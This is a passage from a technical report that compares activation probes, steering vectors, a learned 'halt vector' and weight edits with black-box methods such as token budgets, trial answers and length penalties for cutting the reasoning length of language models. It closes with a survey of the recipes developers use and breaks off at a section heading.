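Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it can be computed from the output probabilities alone. The probe did better than entropy on the easiest benchmark but worse on the other two. On this evidence, reading activations has no consistent advantage over entropy at the start of a trace.

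### Why multiple-choice recall flatters a probe

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger savings. The study tested the full 671B version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU). A probe predicts which of the four letters the model will eventually choose. Once the probe's confidence is high enough, the software stops the model and returns that letter.

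A linear probe on one token's activation predicted R1's final letter on MMLU only 32% of the time, little better than chance. Boppana and colleagues had more success with an attention probe, which pools the activations of all tokens so far using learned weights. It was right 88% of the time on average across the trace. A probe trained on random labels stayed near chance, so the attention probe was probably reading the answer from the activations rather than computing it.

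With a confidence threshold of 95%, the rule saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of tokens and also kept 97% of accuracy. The paper's abstract lists different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, without the corresponding thresholds.

All of these savings are relative to full reasoning. Boppana and colleagues did not test a static budget or a stopping rule based on trial answers, but they collected trial answers throughout the traces to study when the model settles on an answer. Early in R1's MMLU traces, when the probe and the trial answer disagreed, the trial answer was right more often. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, the probe was right more often. A trial answer on a multiple-choice question takes only one generated token, so replacing trial answers with the probe would have saved little, provided the trace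 stayed in memory.

MMLU also makes early exit look better than it would on most reasoning tasks, because its questions mainly test recall. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in R1's answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of them, R1 went through all four options three times and the probe's confidence didn't change. A developer can save tokens on questions like these without a probe, by turning reasoning off. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, DeepSeek-V4's mode without reasoning keeps about 95% of the accuracy of its ordinary reasoning mode. Dong and colleagues found that on at least half of the MMLU-Pro questions Qwen3 answered correctly with full reasoning, its trial answer was correct before any reasoning and stayed correct throughout.

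The multiple-choice format also helps, because the probe only has to pick one of four letters, and a model can favor a letter before it has worked anything out. An open-ended mathematics problem doesn't come with a list of answers, and the activations can't contain an answer the model hasn't calculated yet. Even on MMLU, the signal depends on whether the model learned the facts in training. The same kind of probe predicted the final letter 64% of the time for the 7B R1-Distill model and 55% for the 1.5B.

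One result suggests that early exit and steering might remove different text. Backtracking, sudden realizations and second thoughts were less than half as common per step in traces with consistently high confidence. Boppana and colleagues infer that these moments usually reflect real uncertainty. If so, a stopping rule saves the most on confident traces, which contain less backtracking for a steering vector to suppress.

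### Getting the stop signal from a draft model

*SpecExit*, from Yang, Bai and colleagues (2025) at Tencent, builds early exit into speculative decoding, which many operators already use to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Recent draft models predict more accurately because they take the large model's hidden states as input. SpecExit gives the draft model three extra outputs: confidence, progress through the reasoning, and the number of reasoning tokens still needed. The software gets these signals along with the predicted tokens, so it doesn't need to generate trial answers while serving customers.

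SpecExit still needs trial answers, but only for training, not on every request. For each completed trace, the training procedure ends the reasoning after each paragraph in turn and checks whether the final answer stays the same. The earliest point where it does marks the end of the useful reasoning, and the draft model learns to predict how far away that point is.

The raw signals fluctuate, so the software smooths them:

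$$x_t = 0.1\, s_t + 0.9\, x_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the newest value and $x_t$ the smoothed one. If a signal has been steady at 0.5 and jumps to 1 for a single step, the smoothed value rises only to 0.55. At each paragraph break, the software ends the reasoning if smoothed confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3, and fewer than 200 tokens seem to remain.

On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, the methods changed tokens and total running time as follows, compared with ordinary full reasoning:

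| | GSM8K: tokens, time | MATH-500: tokens, time | GPQA Diamond: tokens, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | −32%, +48% | −27%, −2% | 0%, +55% |
| Speculative decoding alone | 0%, −10% | −1%, −25% | −1%, −35% |
| SpecExit | −54%, −51% | −29%, −31% | −22%, −58% |

SpecExit lost 1.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K and none on the other two benchmarks. Its abstract gives an average reduction of 66%, but that number matches only one result, GSM8K on the 8B R1-Distill model.

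SpecExit beats DEER in every column, most clearly on time. Part of the time saving comes from speculative decoding, which would speed up any stopping rule. Once speculative decoding was in place, the stop signals cut the time on MATH-500 by only another 7%. DEER's slowness may also be specific to this implementation. When Dong and colleagues took nearly ten trial answers per MATH-500 question on a standard serving engine, the time per generated token stayed within 2% of that of full reasoning. With the cache switched off, it rose by just 4%, because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

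Yang and colleagues did not compare SpecExit with a static budget. SpecExit's results depend heavily on the smoothing formula. Across four benchmarks, the other formulas they tried, including no smoothing, lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on average, while the chosen one gained a point. They made this comparison on the same benchmarks as their main results, so SpecExit may do somewhat worse on new questions.

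This report counts SpecExit as interpretability-derived because its stop signal comes from activations. But the idea of having a draft model read them comes from engineering work on faster generation. A developer could build SpecExit without any interest in how the model represents its answers.

### Choosing a threshold that limits the damage

An operator cannot tell directly from a probe's threshold how many correct answers the stopping rule will lose. Dong and colleagues describe three earlier methods that can read activations and that handle this problem differently. TERMINATOR trains a classifier to predict where the final answer first appears in the trace, but does not guarantee a limit on losses. Thought Calibration uses a statistical test to set the threshold for its probes. Conformal Thinking also sets thresholds with a statistical test, but for several kinds of signal, including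 probes and output confidence, and it adds a second threshold for giving up on questions the model is unlikely to solve. No single signal was the most efficient at every level of risk.

Dong and colleagues use the same test as Thought Calibration, which is called Learn-then-Test. Suppose the operator tries a rule on $n$ labelled questions that played no part in its training, and it loses $k$ of them, meaning that only full reasoning gets them right. If the true share of lost questions were 5%, the chance of seeing so few losses would be

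$$p = \Pr[\text{Bin}(n,\,0.05) \le k]$$

where $\text{Bin}$ is the binomial distribution. The rule passes if $p$ is at most 0.05. With no losses at all, $p = 0.95^n$, so the operator needs at least 59 questions. With 250 questions, a rule may lose at most six, or 2.4%. The operator then deploys the cheapest rule that passes.

### Trial answers against a static budget

Dong and colleagues applied this test to two kinds of black-box rule. The first was a fixed token limit, chosen from a fine grid. The second interrupted the model up to 14 times to get a trial answer and fed eight features into a small classifier. The features included the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in the trial answer, whether the answer had changed, and how often words like "wait" had appeared.

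They used four models and five benchmarks, in 15 combinations. AQuA, the one benchmark new here, consists of multiple-choice mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage of tokens saved by the static budget and then by the trial-answer rule, with at most 5% of questions lost:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1 / 45.7 | 33.6 / 50.6 | 16.5 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
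| MATH-500 | 13.7 / 25.2 | 18.3 / 28.7 | 22.9 / 18.8 | 21.2 / 14.9 |
| AQuA | 18.7 / 29.1 | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 19.2 | – | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 / 26.0 | 33.4 / 19.2 | 24.2 / 19.8 | 30.2 / 23.9 |

The static budget saved 20.5% on average and the trial-answer rule saved 22.7%, but each saved much more than the other in some tests. The trial-answer rule saved 10 to 17 points more on open-ended mathematics with the Qwen3 models, while the static budget saved more on MMLU-Pro with all four models.

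The models' wrong answers explain much of the result on MMLU-Pro. With full reasoning, the models get 18 to 41% of its questions wrong, compared with 3 to 8% for the Qwen3 models on mathematics. Cutting the traces for questions the models get wrong loses no correct answers, and the static budget cuts every long trace. The models also get many GPQA Diamond questions wrong, but the budget there has to be large because, on a tenth of the questions that the Qwen3 models get right, the answer settles only after about 6,000 to 7,500 tokens.

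Rules that used a single signal did worse than either. Dong and colleagues tested four, including versions of DEER's confidence score and of agreement between successive answers. Certified together, they saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer, so a rule that uses only one signal can stay under the 5% limit only with a strict threshold, which rarely stops the model early. The tested rules were simplified versions that all checked at the same 14 points, so the result doesn't rank the original systems. It does suggest that beating DEER alone, as SpecExit does, is not a strong enough test.

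Dong and colleagues trained the classifier to predict whether stopping is safe, which includes cases where the model would fail anyway. When they instead trained it to predict whether the trial answer was correct, as Zhang and colleagues trained their probe, it saved 4 to 10 points less on mathematics with Qwen3. A rule that stops only at a correct answer lets the model continue on questions it will never solve. However, the correctness label was better in three of the 15 combinations.

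The trial-answer rule's lead also depends on the price of re-sent text. On mathematics with Qwen3, the lead disappeared once that price reached a threshold, which ranged from 2.6% to 7.9% of the price of output. At prices like Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.2, cached text is well below that range and uncached text is far above it. Checking less often raises the threshold. With four checks instead of 14, the rule kept its lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B until re-sent text cost 34% as much as output.

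### The activation probe under the same limit

Dong and colleagues then replaced the eight features with activations from Qwen3-8B. They tried four layers, compressed each activation to 64 numbers, and fitted a linear probe that checked at the same 14 points. They tested it on two tasks:

| Tokens saved | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Static budget | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Trial-answer rule | 25.2% | 26.0% |
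| Activation probe | 14.1% | 18.9% |

On MATH-500, the probe saved about as much as a single fixed token limit and much less than the trial-answer rule. On MMLU-Pro, it saved the least of the three. Compared with the best black-box rule, it saved 11.1 points less on MATH-500 and 12.2 points less on MMLU-Pro.

These differences are uncertain. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, and the middle 95% of the results ran from −21.9 to +1.3 points on MATH-500 and from −23.8 to +1.3 on MMLU-Pro. The model also wrote only one trace per question, so the probe could do somewhat better or worse on another set of traces. When Dong and colleagues retested the two black-box rules on newly sampled MMLU-Pro traces, the trial-answer rule beat the static budget in one of three runs.

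The ranking changes if re-sent text costs a quarter as much as output. The trial-answer rule then saves nothing, because every version that passes the test costs more than full reasoning. The probe, which needs only one trial answer, saves 9.5% on MATH-500, where the static budget saves 7.1%, and 14.7% on MMLU-Pro, where the static budget saves 22.5%. But few operators would pay this price, since anyone who can read activations can normally cache the trace too.

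The probe was weak. It ranked a randomly chosen safe stopping point above a randomly chosen unsafe one 69% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU-Pro. Changing the layer or adding the token count made little difference, and savings ranged from 12.6 to 16.6% on MATH-500 and from 18.0 to 22.0% on MMLU-Pro.

A stronger probe might well do better. Zhang and colleagues' probe reached 84% on MATH, probably in part because it read the activations at the end of a passage that contained an answer. Dong and colleagues' probe read whichever token fell at each checking point, possibly in the middle of a calculation. The two probes also used different models and predicted different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe failed on single tokens, but an attention probe succeeded on the same traces. Testing an attention probe under the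 5% limit against both black-box rules would be much more informative than another comparison with full reasoning.

It would also help to test a classifier that uses both activations and trial answers. If activations contain useful information that trial answers don't, this classifier should save more computation than one given trial answers alone. Dong and colleagues did not test this, so a probe that does worse than trial answers on its own could still improve results when combined with them.

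### Stopping a model or training it

Every stopping rule leaves the model's habits unchanged. Dong and colleagues also tested the 7B version of AdaptThink, which reinforcement learning had taught to skip its reasoning on easy questions. They compared it with the black-box rules applied to the R1-Distill model it was trained from:

| | Saved by AdaptThink | Questions AdaptThink lost | Saved by the best stopping rule |
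|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.4% | 4.5% | 19.6% |
| MATH-500 | 56.3% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6% | 9.5% | 28.5% |

On mathematics, training saved about twice as much as stopping early and was more accurate, scoring 89.9% on MATH-500 against 86.8% for the static budget. Some of this lead may not carry over to models that have already had full reinforcement learning. But the gap in savings on MATH-500 is 31 points, and closing it would take a far better probe than the one Dong and colleagues built.

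On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved less than a static budget and lost nearly twice the permitted share of questions. Its average accuracy fell by only one point because it also correctly answered some questions that the original model had missed. Some of these gains and losses are probably due to chance, because AdaptThink writes a new response to each question, and even two runs of the same model would disagree on some questions. A stopping rule, by contrast, cuts an existing trace. AdaptThink's developers tested it on mathematics, and its skill at choosing when to reason may not carry over well to other subjects.

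Dong and colleagues applied the stopping rules only to the original model, so their results don't show how much those rules would still save on AdaptThink's traces.

### When the questions change

The 5% limit holds only for questions like those used to calibrate the rules. Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one benchmark and tested them on another with the same model, for 44 pairs of tasks. The static budget and the trial-answer rule each exceeded the limit in 18 pairs. In the worst case, the static budget lost 50.8% of the questions and the trial-answer rule lost 45.0%.

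Nearly all the failures came from moving to a task with longer traces. When Qwen3-8B moved from GSM8K, where the rules were calibrated, to MATH-500, the static budget lost 22.6% of the questions and the trial-answer rule lost 21.6%. Both rules still saved more than 70% of the tokens, so an operator watching only the token count would have missed the failure. When the move was to a task with shorter traces, the rules were usually safe but stopped too late and missed much of the possible saving.

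Dong and colleagues did not test whether their activation probe transfers between tasks, but probes seem to have the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues used a probe trained on MATH on AIME, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual results grew from 3 points to 28. With a gap that large, a threshold of 0.85 is a poor guide to the chance that an answer is correct. A probe trained on logic puzzles had a gap of 19 points on MATH. Boppana and colleagues' probe for R1 stayed well calibrated when moved from MMLU to GPQA Diamond, but their probe for gpt-oss-120b became overconfident.

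Recalibration fixed the problem for both black-box rules. After Dong and colleagues set the limits again with questions from the new task, the average loss stayed below 5% in all 44 pairs. But the operator first has to notice that the task has changed, and can't tell from the answers sent to customers because a lost answer looks like any other. To check, the operator has to run the model on a sample of questions with known answers, both with early stopping and with reasoning to the end.

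## Building an internal finding into the model's weights

A steering vector or an activation probe has to run alongside the model whenever the model is in use, which is awkward in optimized serving software. A developer can avoid this by changing the weights once so that the model behaves as if it were being steered. The result is an ordinary model file that runs at normal speed in standard software.

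Researchers have built internal findings into a model's weights by training the model to reproduce its own steered activations, by editing the weights with a formula, and by fine-tuning on text from a steered model. The results are competitive with those of some simple training methods, but no study shows an advantage over a well-tuned length penalty.

### Finding the halt vector

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, found that the 7B R1-Distill model's confidence in the correct answer typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, though its traces ran to about 3,700. They estimate that stopping at the best internal moment would raise accuracy on their development problems from 66.4% to 82.3%. Further reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1%.

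The confidence measure here depends on knowing the correct answer, which a deployed model doesn't have, so 82.3% is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic target. This dependence may also explain why the result seems to conflict with Vitenko's finding that returning a settled answer lowers accuracy by 13.7 points, since Vitenko's rule used only the agreement between trial answers.

To find a direction related to stopping, Jayabahu and Adeleke sampled eight traces on each of 83 problems and kept those with correct answers. In each trace, they located the point after which the model always gave the first token of the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9. They subtracted the average layer-18 activation before that point from the average after it, then averaged the differences over all usable traces. They scaled the result to length 1 to get the halt vector, $u$.

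Each difference is between two averages from the same trace, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the result, though they might explain Huang and colleagues' steering vector. Position in the text still could, because the "after" tokens always come later. Jayabahu and Adeleke accept this, reasoning that pushing a model toward its late-trace state makes it finish, as it normally does at that point.

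$u$ works badly as an ordinary steering vector. Adding it at 10% of the average activation's length shortened the median trace by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to 56%. At 25%, the model wrote a median of 18 tokens and got 12% of the answers right. Adding $u$ makes the model stop whether or not it has an answer, so something else has to determine when it stops.

To set the timing, Jayabahu and Adeleke found the earliest point in each training trace at which a trial answer was correct. This requires known solutions during training but not afterwards.

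### Reproducing the whole steered activation

The model has 28 layers. Jayabahu and Adeleke added a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices, to layers 0 to 18 and froze layers 19 to 27. The lower layers learn to produce the halt vector, and the frozen layers respond to it as before.

Jayabahu and Adeleke tried the obvious training objective, increasing the activation's component along $u$ once the answer is available, and the model reasoned for longer. The version that moved furthest along $u$ wrote 43% more on its own training problems, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 57%.

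Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates, that $u$ points along the first, and that steering would change an activation from (1, 4) to (3, 4). An objective that depends only on the first coordinate gives (3, 4) and (3, −2) the same score, even though later layers may need the second coordinate, for instance to continue a calculation.

The objective that worked compares the whole activation with a steered target:

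$$h_t^* = h_t^{\text{base}} + s_t\,\frac{\alpha}{100}\,\bar H\,u$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{\|h_t - h_t^*\|^2}{\left(\frac{\alpha}{100}\,\bar H\right)^2}$$

Here $h_t^{\text{base}}$ is the original model's activation at token $t$, $\bar H$ is the average length of its activations, $T$ is the set of reasoning tokens, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength as a percentage. The schedule $s_t$ reaches its peak at the first correct trial answer and stays there. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the original text, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

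In the example, the steering shift has length 2. The target (3, 4) has an error of 0, the unchanged activation (1, 4) has an error of 4/4 = 1, and (3, −2) has an error of 36/4 = 9, so distorting the second coordinate is now much worse than leaving the activation unchanged.

Measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. For every unit of movement along $u$, the failed versions moved at least 5.2 units sideways (in other directions), while the two measured versions trained on the whole activation moved at most 3.7. Versions with more sideways movement were also less accurate. The final model still moved further sideways than along $u$, so it reproduces the steered activation only roughly. Jayabahu and Adeleke also tested the explanation by adding a penalty on sideways movement to the failed objective, but the penalty suppressed nearly all movement along $u$ too, so the test was uninformative.

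### Results on new problems

The final adapter used $\alpha = 25$ and $\lambda = 1$ and trained for 12 passes over 24 problems, without reinforcement learning. Jayabahu and Adeleke tested it on five sets of problems it had not seen:

| | Accuracy: original → halt | Mean reasoning tokens: original → halt | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems similar to the training set | 84.5% → 83.5% | 6,617 → 5,014 | 24% |
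| MATH-500 | 93.4% → 93.0% | 3,101 → 2,495 | 20% |
| AMC | 81.3% → 82.2% | 6,280 → 4,760 | 24% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2% → 49.2% | 10,413 → 7,898 | 24% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% → 38.5% | 10,808 → 8,376 | 22% |

Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model gained none of the 16 points that perfect stopping might add. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave similar savings.

The choice of direction matters. Jayabahu and Adeleke repeated the training at the same steering strength with two other directions. With the "value axis", which Jiang and colleagues had linked to a model's confidence, the saving on AMC was 2%. With a random direction, traces became 3% longer. The 24% saving therefore isn't just a side effect of fine-tuning on 24 problems.

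Some of the saving comes from traces that would otherwise have reached the 16,000-token limit still unfinished. The share of such traces fell from 31% to 6% on AIME 2024 and from 38% to 9% on AIME 2025. As with AdaptThink, the limit probably makes the accuracy comparison too favourable to the shortened model.

All these results come from one model that had not been through full reinforcement learning, so the halt vector might save less on a finished product.

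### Failed rewards and imitation

Jayabahu and Adeleke developed the halt vector after several black-box approaches failed. They first tried reinforcement learning. An ordinary length penalty saved 5.9% on AMC, and the best of their more elaborate rewards, which gave each problem its own token budget, saved 4.5%. They conclude that a single reward for a trace of about 5,000 tokens can't teach the model where to stop.

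That conclusion is too strong. On the same 7B model, DLER shortened responses by 69% with a simple token limit and no loss of accuracy. The small savings here are probably due more to the particular training runs than to length penalties in general.

They then fine-tuned the model to imitate shortened versions of its own correct traces. They cut each trace shortly after the first correct trial answer and added the final answer, then trained on 900 of these shortened traces and 400 full ones. The tokens that end the reasoning made up only 0.34% of the training loss, so most of the training was on text the model could already write. Its traces on the training problems grew from 6,505 to 7,174 tokens. Doubling the weight of the ending tokens in the loss shortened traces by 13% and lowered accuracy by 4 points, while giving them ten times the weight shortened traces by 49% and lowered accuracy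 by 24 points.

Preference training also failed to shorten the traces, even though the model learned to rank the short trace above the long one every time. Each short trace was largely the beginning of the corresponding long one, so making the long trace less likely also made the short one less likely.

### The halt vector and DEER

Jayabahu and Adeleke say plainly that they do not claim to beat a well-tuned length penalty or early exit on the trade-off between length and accuracy. Their main comparison with DEER uses random sampling for the halt model and greedy decoding for DEER. But they also ran the halt model greedily, which allows a fairer comparison. Each cell gives reasoning tokens and accuracy:

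| Greedy decoding | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | Similar problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3,549, 87.6% | 6,796, 77.1% | 11,560, 46.7% | 8,352, 66.0% |
| Halt | 2,841, 88.6% | 6,899, 68.7% | 9,513, 40.0% | 7,238, 67.0% |
| DEER, threshold 0.98 | 1,947, 87.8% | 4,236, 74.7% | 8,733, 43.3% | 3,764, 71.0% |
| DEER, threshold 0.95 | 1,629, 83.6% | 4,062, 68.7% | 8,536, 40.0% | 3,008, 71.0% |
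| Halt and DEER, threshold 0.95 | 1,415, 82.8% | 3,513, 69.9% | 6,409, 40.0% | 2,483, 70.0% |

With the stricter threshold, DEER uses fewer tokens than the halt model on all four sets and is more accurate on three. Under greedy decoding, the halt model saves no tokens on AMC. These are single runs, and greedy decoding makes the model loop, which favours a method that can stop it from outside. Still, the halt vector does worse than DEER overall in these runs.

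The last row is more encouraging, since adding the halt adapter to DEER at the same threshold cut a further 13 to 25% of the tokens and changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The two methods evidently remove partly different text. This is a rare direct measurement of what an interpretability-derived method adds to a black-box one already in place. It doesn't show that the added method has to come from interpretability, because training a model with a length penalty might also leave DEER with less to cut.

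### Editing weights with a formula

A developer can also edit the weights directly, without any training. Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *ThinkEdit* to fix overly short reasoning, after noticing that R1-Distill models sometimes write very brief traces and get even simple problems wrong.

Sun and colleagues collected responses to 1,000 grade-school problems and subtracted the average activation in traces under 100 tokens from the average in traces over 1,000. Steering toward short reasoning consistently lowered accuracy. They then looked for the attention heads responsible. These are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they measured how strongly its average output pointed toward short reasoning, and they edited the output weights $W$ of the heads with the highest scores:

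$$W \leftarrow W\,(I - v v^\top)$$

Here $v$ is the short-reasoning direction, scaled to length 1, and $I$ is the identity matrix. After the edit, the outputs of these heads have no component along $v$. In the published version, the edit changes about 4% of the heads and 0.2% of the model's parameters. Accuracy rose by 3.34 points overall and by 6.39 points on the shortest responses.

ThinkEdit isn't a way to save tokens. An earlier version, which edited half as many heads, shortened the average trace by only 0.5%. That version raised accuracy by an average of 2.43 points across three models and five tests. Nearly half of that gain came from the 1.5B model's rise from 68.5% to 86.2% on elementary mathematics, where the unedited model had sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format. Sun and colleagues also left "Please reason step by step" out of their prompts, and an instruction like that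 might have prevented some of the overly brief traces.

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun and colleagues apply a similar idea to shortening traces. They calculate the cosine $g_i$ between a steering vector and the average output of each attention head and neuron, and use it to set the size of an edit to that component:

$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\beta,\,0)}{\rho(1-\beta)}$$

The settings $\rho$ and $\beta$ control the size and spread of the edits. If $\rho = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a component with a cosine of 0.3 gets an edit of size 0.5, and one with a cosine below 0.1 stays unchanged. A positive $\lambda_i$ strengthens the component's output along the steering vector, and a negative one weakens it.

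At matched accuracy, Steer2Edit shortened reasoning by 12.2% more than the best of three ordinary steering methods. Most of the effect came from edits to neurons spread over many layers, while editing attention heads alone did little. The edits can greatly reduce accuracy on hard questions. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the best-performing edits reduced MATH-500 traces from 6,675 to 4,136 tokens, but the model scored only 44.4% on GPQA, compared with 67.5% for a variant that barely shortened MATH-500 traces.

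Steer2Edit also compares its method with black-box training on the same small dataset. Fine-tuning all the weights on the concise examples used to build the steering vector shortened reasoning about as much as ordinary steering did, so Steer2Edit had the better trade-off. But imitating concise examples is a weak baseline, as Jayabahu and Adeleke's experiments showed.

### Training on steered traces

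Steering can also produce training data. Vitenko had Qwen3-8B answer MATH training questions four times without steering and four times with the VERS steering vector. For 6,268 questions, both sets contained a usable correct trace. Vitenko trained one student model on the shortest correct unsteered trace for each question and another on the shortest correct steered trace. Two more students used preference training, one with unsteered traces as the preferred examples and the other with steered traces.

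Vitenko then tested all four without steering. Each cell gives the tokens saved and the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Student | 1,000 mixed MATH questions | 400 hard MATH questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of natural traces | 0.2%, −0.52 | 2.1%, −0.88 |
| Imitation of steered traces | 33.2%, −0.85 | 28.7%, −1.44 |
| Preference training, natural | 8.5%, −0.12 | 7.7%, −0.25 |
| Preference training, steered | 9.7%, −0.40 | 9.7%, −0.50 |

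With imitation, almost all of the reduction in tokens comes from steering. The steered training set contained 34% fewer tokens than the natural one, and the student used 33% fewer on the mixed questions. Picking the shortest of four natural traces changed the model's style too little to matter. Steered traces added little with preference training.

The student was less accurate than its teacher. On the hard questions, the 8B model lost 0.31 points of accuracy when Vitenko steered it directly, while the student lost 1.44. On harder competition problems, the student used 15.7% fewer tokens but lost 4.5 points. Each student came from a single training run.

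The result was less favourable to steering on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where a black-box method achieved most of the saving and lost much less accuracy. With all weights trained, imitation of steered traces saved 29.2% on MATH-500 and lost 2.8 points of accuracy. The black-box method, preference training on natural traces, saved 25.3% and lost 1.0 point. On a second set of 400 MATH questions, imitation saved 25.5% and preference training saved 23.0%, but only imitation reduced accuracy.

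The study isolates what steering adds to ordinary traces, but developers can get short traces in other ways. The one-line prompt asking for concise solutions saved 24 to 37% on Qwen3-1.7B, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron's medium-effort mode on another model's medium-effort responses. Vitenko did not train a student on prompted traces, so we can't tell whether developers need steering to produce the training data.

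### Little data and a flexible stopping point

The halt vector's clearest potential advantage is that it needs little data and compute to train. Jayabahu and Adeleke used 24 problems to train the adapter and 83 to find the direction, and the training ran on a single processor. Arora and Zanette's length penalty used 3,200 questions and about 20 hours on four or eight processors. The count of 24 excludes some preparation, because Jayabahu and Adeleke had to find problems on which the model reaches the answer early.

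More data did not improve the method. When Jayabahu and Adeleke trained a single adapter on 150 problems for the same number of passes, the saving on new problems fell to 0.2%. They suggest that the ordinary language-modelling loss gradually overwhelmed the steering target. Averaging adapters trained on separate groups of 24 problems avoided the drop, but the savings stayed about the same with up to 144 problems. A developer with thousands of checked problems would therefore gain little from the extra data.

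VERS computes its steering vector from one trace, but it relies on an autoencoder trained on roughly 900,000 text positions. Once the vector exists, it can reduce the number of tokens needed to generate training data. In a separate test on 400 MATH questions, Vitenko generated steered traces first and used ordinary ones only when those failed. This took 29.5% fewer tokens per usable example than sampling only ordinary traces and covered 99.75% of the questions.

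These savings matter little to a large AI developer that already trains its models with reinforcement learning, because adding a length penalty to that training requires almost nothing extra. They could matter to a small team with an open-weight model, few checked answers and no reinforcement learning setup, although such a team can also use a prompt or DEER without any training. Jayabahu and Adeleke did not test a well-tuned length penalty on their 24 problems, and such a penalty might need far fewer than 3,200 questions.

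The halt vector may also adapt better to each problem. On 100 new problems, the share of reasoning it cut correlated at 0.70 with the share that came after the first correct trial answer (95% interval 0.25 to 0.85). A gentler version with $\alpha = 10$ cut reasoning by 11% on problems where the model had a correct answer early on, and left the length almost unchanged on the rest. The standard version cut 25% from the first group and 13% from the second, with no loss of accuracy on the second.

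But Jayabahu and Adeleke compared this adaptivity only with an artificial method that cuts every trace by the same percentage. Real length penalties adapt too. Arora and Zanette's penalty saved 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME, a much wider range than the halt vector's 20 to 24% across benchmarks. A model trained with a length penalty might therefore show a similar correlation on the same 100 problems.

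## What AI developers are known to use

The published recipes for large open-weight models control reasoning length with penalties, example traces and token limits, all of which are black-box methods. Companies also run interpretability tools in production, but the documented ones detect private data or misbehaviour rather than shorten reasoning. Developers of closed models disclose much less, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them already uses a probe or a steering vector to save tokens.

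### Published recipes for open-weight models

Raschka compared how six companies built effort settings into their open-weight models and later added Kimi K3 to the comparison. The table combines those recipes with the one in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its October models. GLM-5 comes from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | What shapes reasoning length in training | What users or operators can set |
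|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | A separate length penalty and context window for each mode, then distillation | Three modes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Medium-effort examples, length-adjusted rewards, traces cut at random points | Three modes and a token budget |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | The same, with new medium-effort examples | Three modes and a token budget |
| Kimi K2.5 | A token budget that training switches on and off | Reasoning on or off |
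| Kimi K3 | Token budgets for each problem, then distillation | Three effort levels |
| GLM-5 | Fine-tuning on examples of each reasoning pattern | Reasoning on or off for each request |
| Qwen3 | Fine-tuning on examples with and without reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reasoning on or off, and a token budget |
| Inkling | A cost per token that depends on the requested effort | A number between 0 and 1 |

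None of these methods reads or changes activations to decide how long the model reasons. DeepSeek stores its teacher models' hidden states during distillation, but only to save memory.

The table can't show what companies left out of their descriptions. Raschka wrote about how developers train effort settings, and such an account could easily omit a probe that ran only in a company's serving software. Raschka also planned to cover research papers on other ways of setting reasoning budgets, but dropped them because most seemed like proofs of concept that might not work in practice.

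NVIDIA trains some of its models to reason at different effort levels. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the model's medium-effort mode uses about 60% fewer tokens than its regular mode, with roughly 7% lower accuracy. NVIDIA's figures for Nemotron 3.5 Super are about 55% fewer tokens and about 9% lower accuracy.

Those losses are large enough to leave room for a better method. NVIDIA would have a good reason to use a steering vector that saved 60% of the tokens and lost only half as much accuracy. The closest published result on a large model is Vitenko's 35% saving on Qwen3-235B, which lost less than a point of accuracy on mathematics problems the model almost always solves. That result is hard to compare with NVIDIA's figures for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which are averages over a broad set of benchmarks.

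NVIDIA takes its short training examples from other companies' models. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it switched from gpt-oss-120B to Kimi K3's low-effort mode. Vitenko showed that steering can also produce short training traces, but a developer who can get low-effort answers from another company's model has less need for a steering vector.

Some savings come from keeping earlier reasoning rather than shortening a trace. DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so in long tasks it had to reconstruct the state of the task. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a simple fix, which is to keep the full reasoning history in conversations that use tools. GLM-5 has a similar option. The experiments on probes and steering vectors mostly used self-contained questions, so they don't measure this kind of waste.

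### Effort settings in closed models

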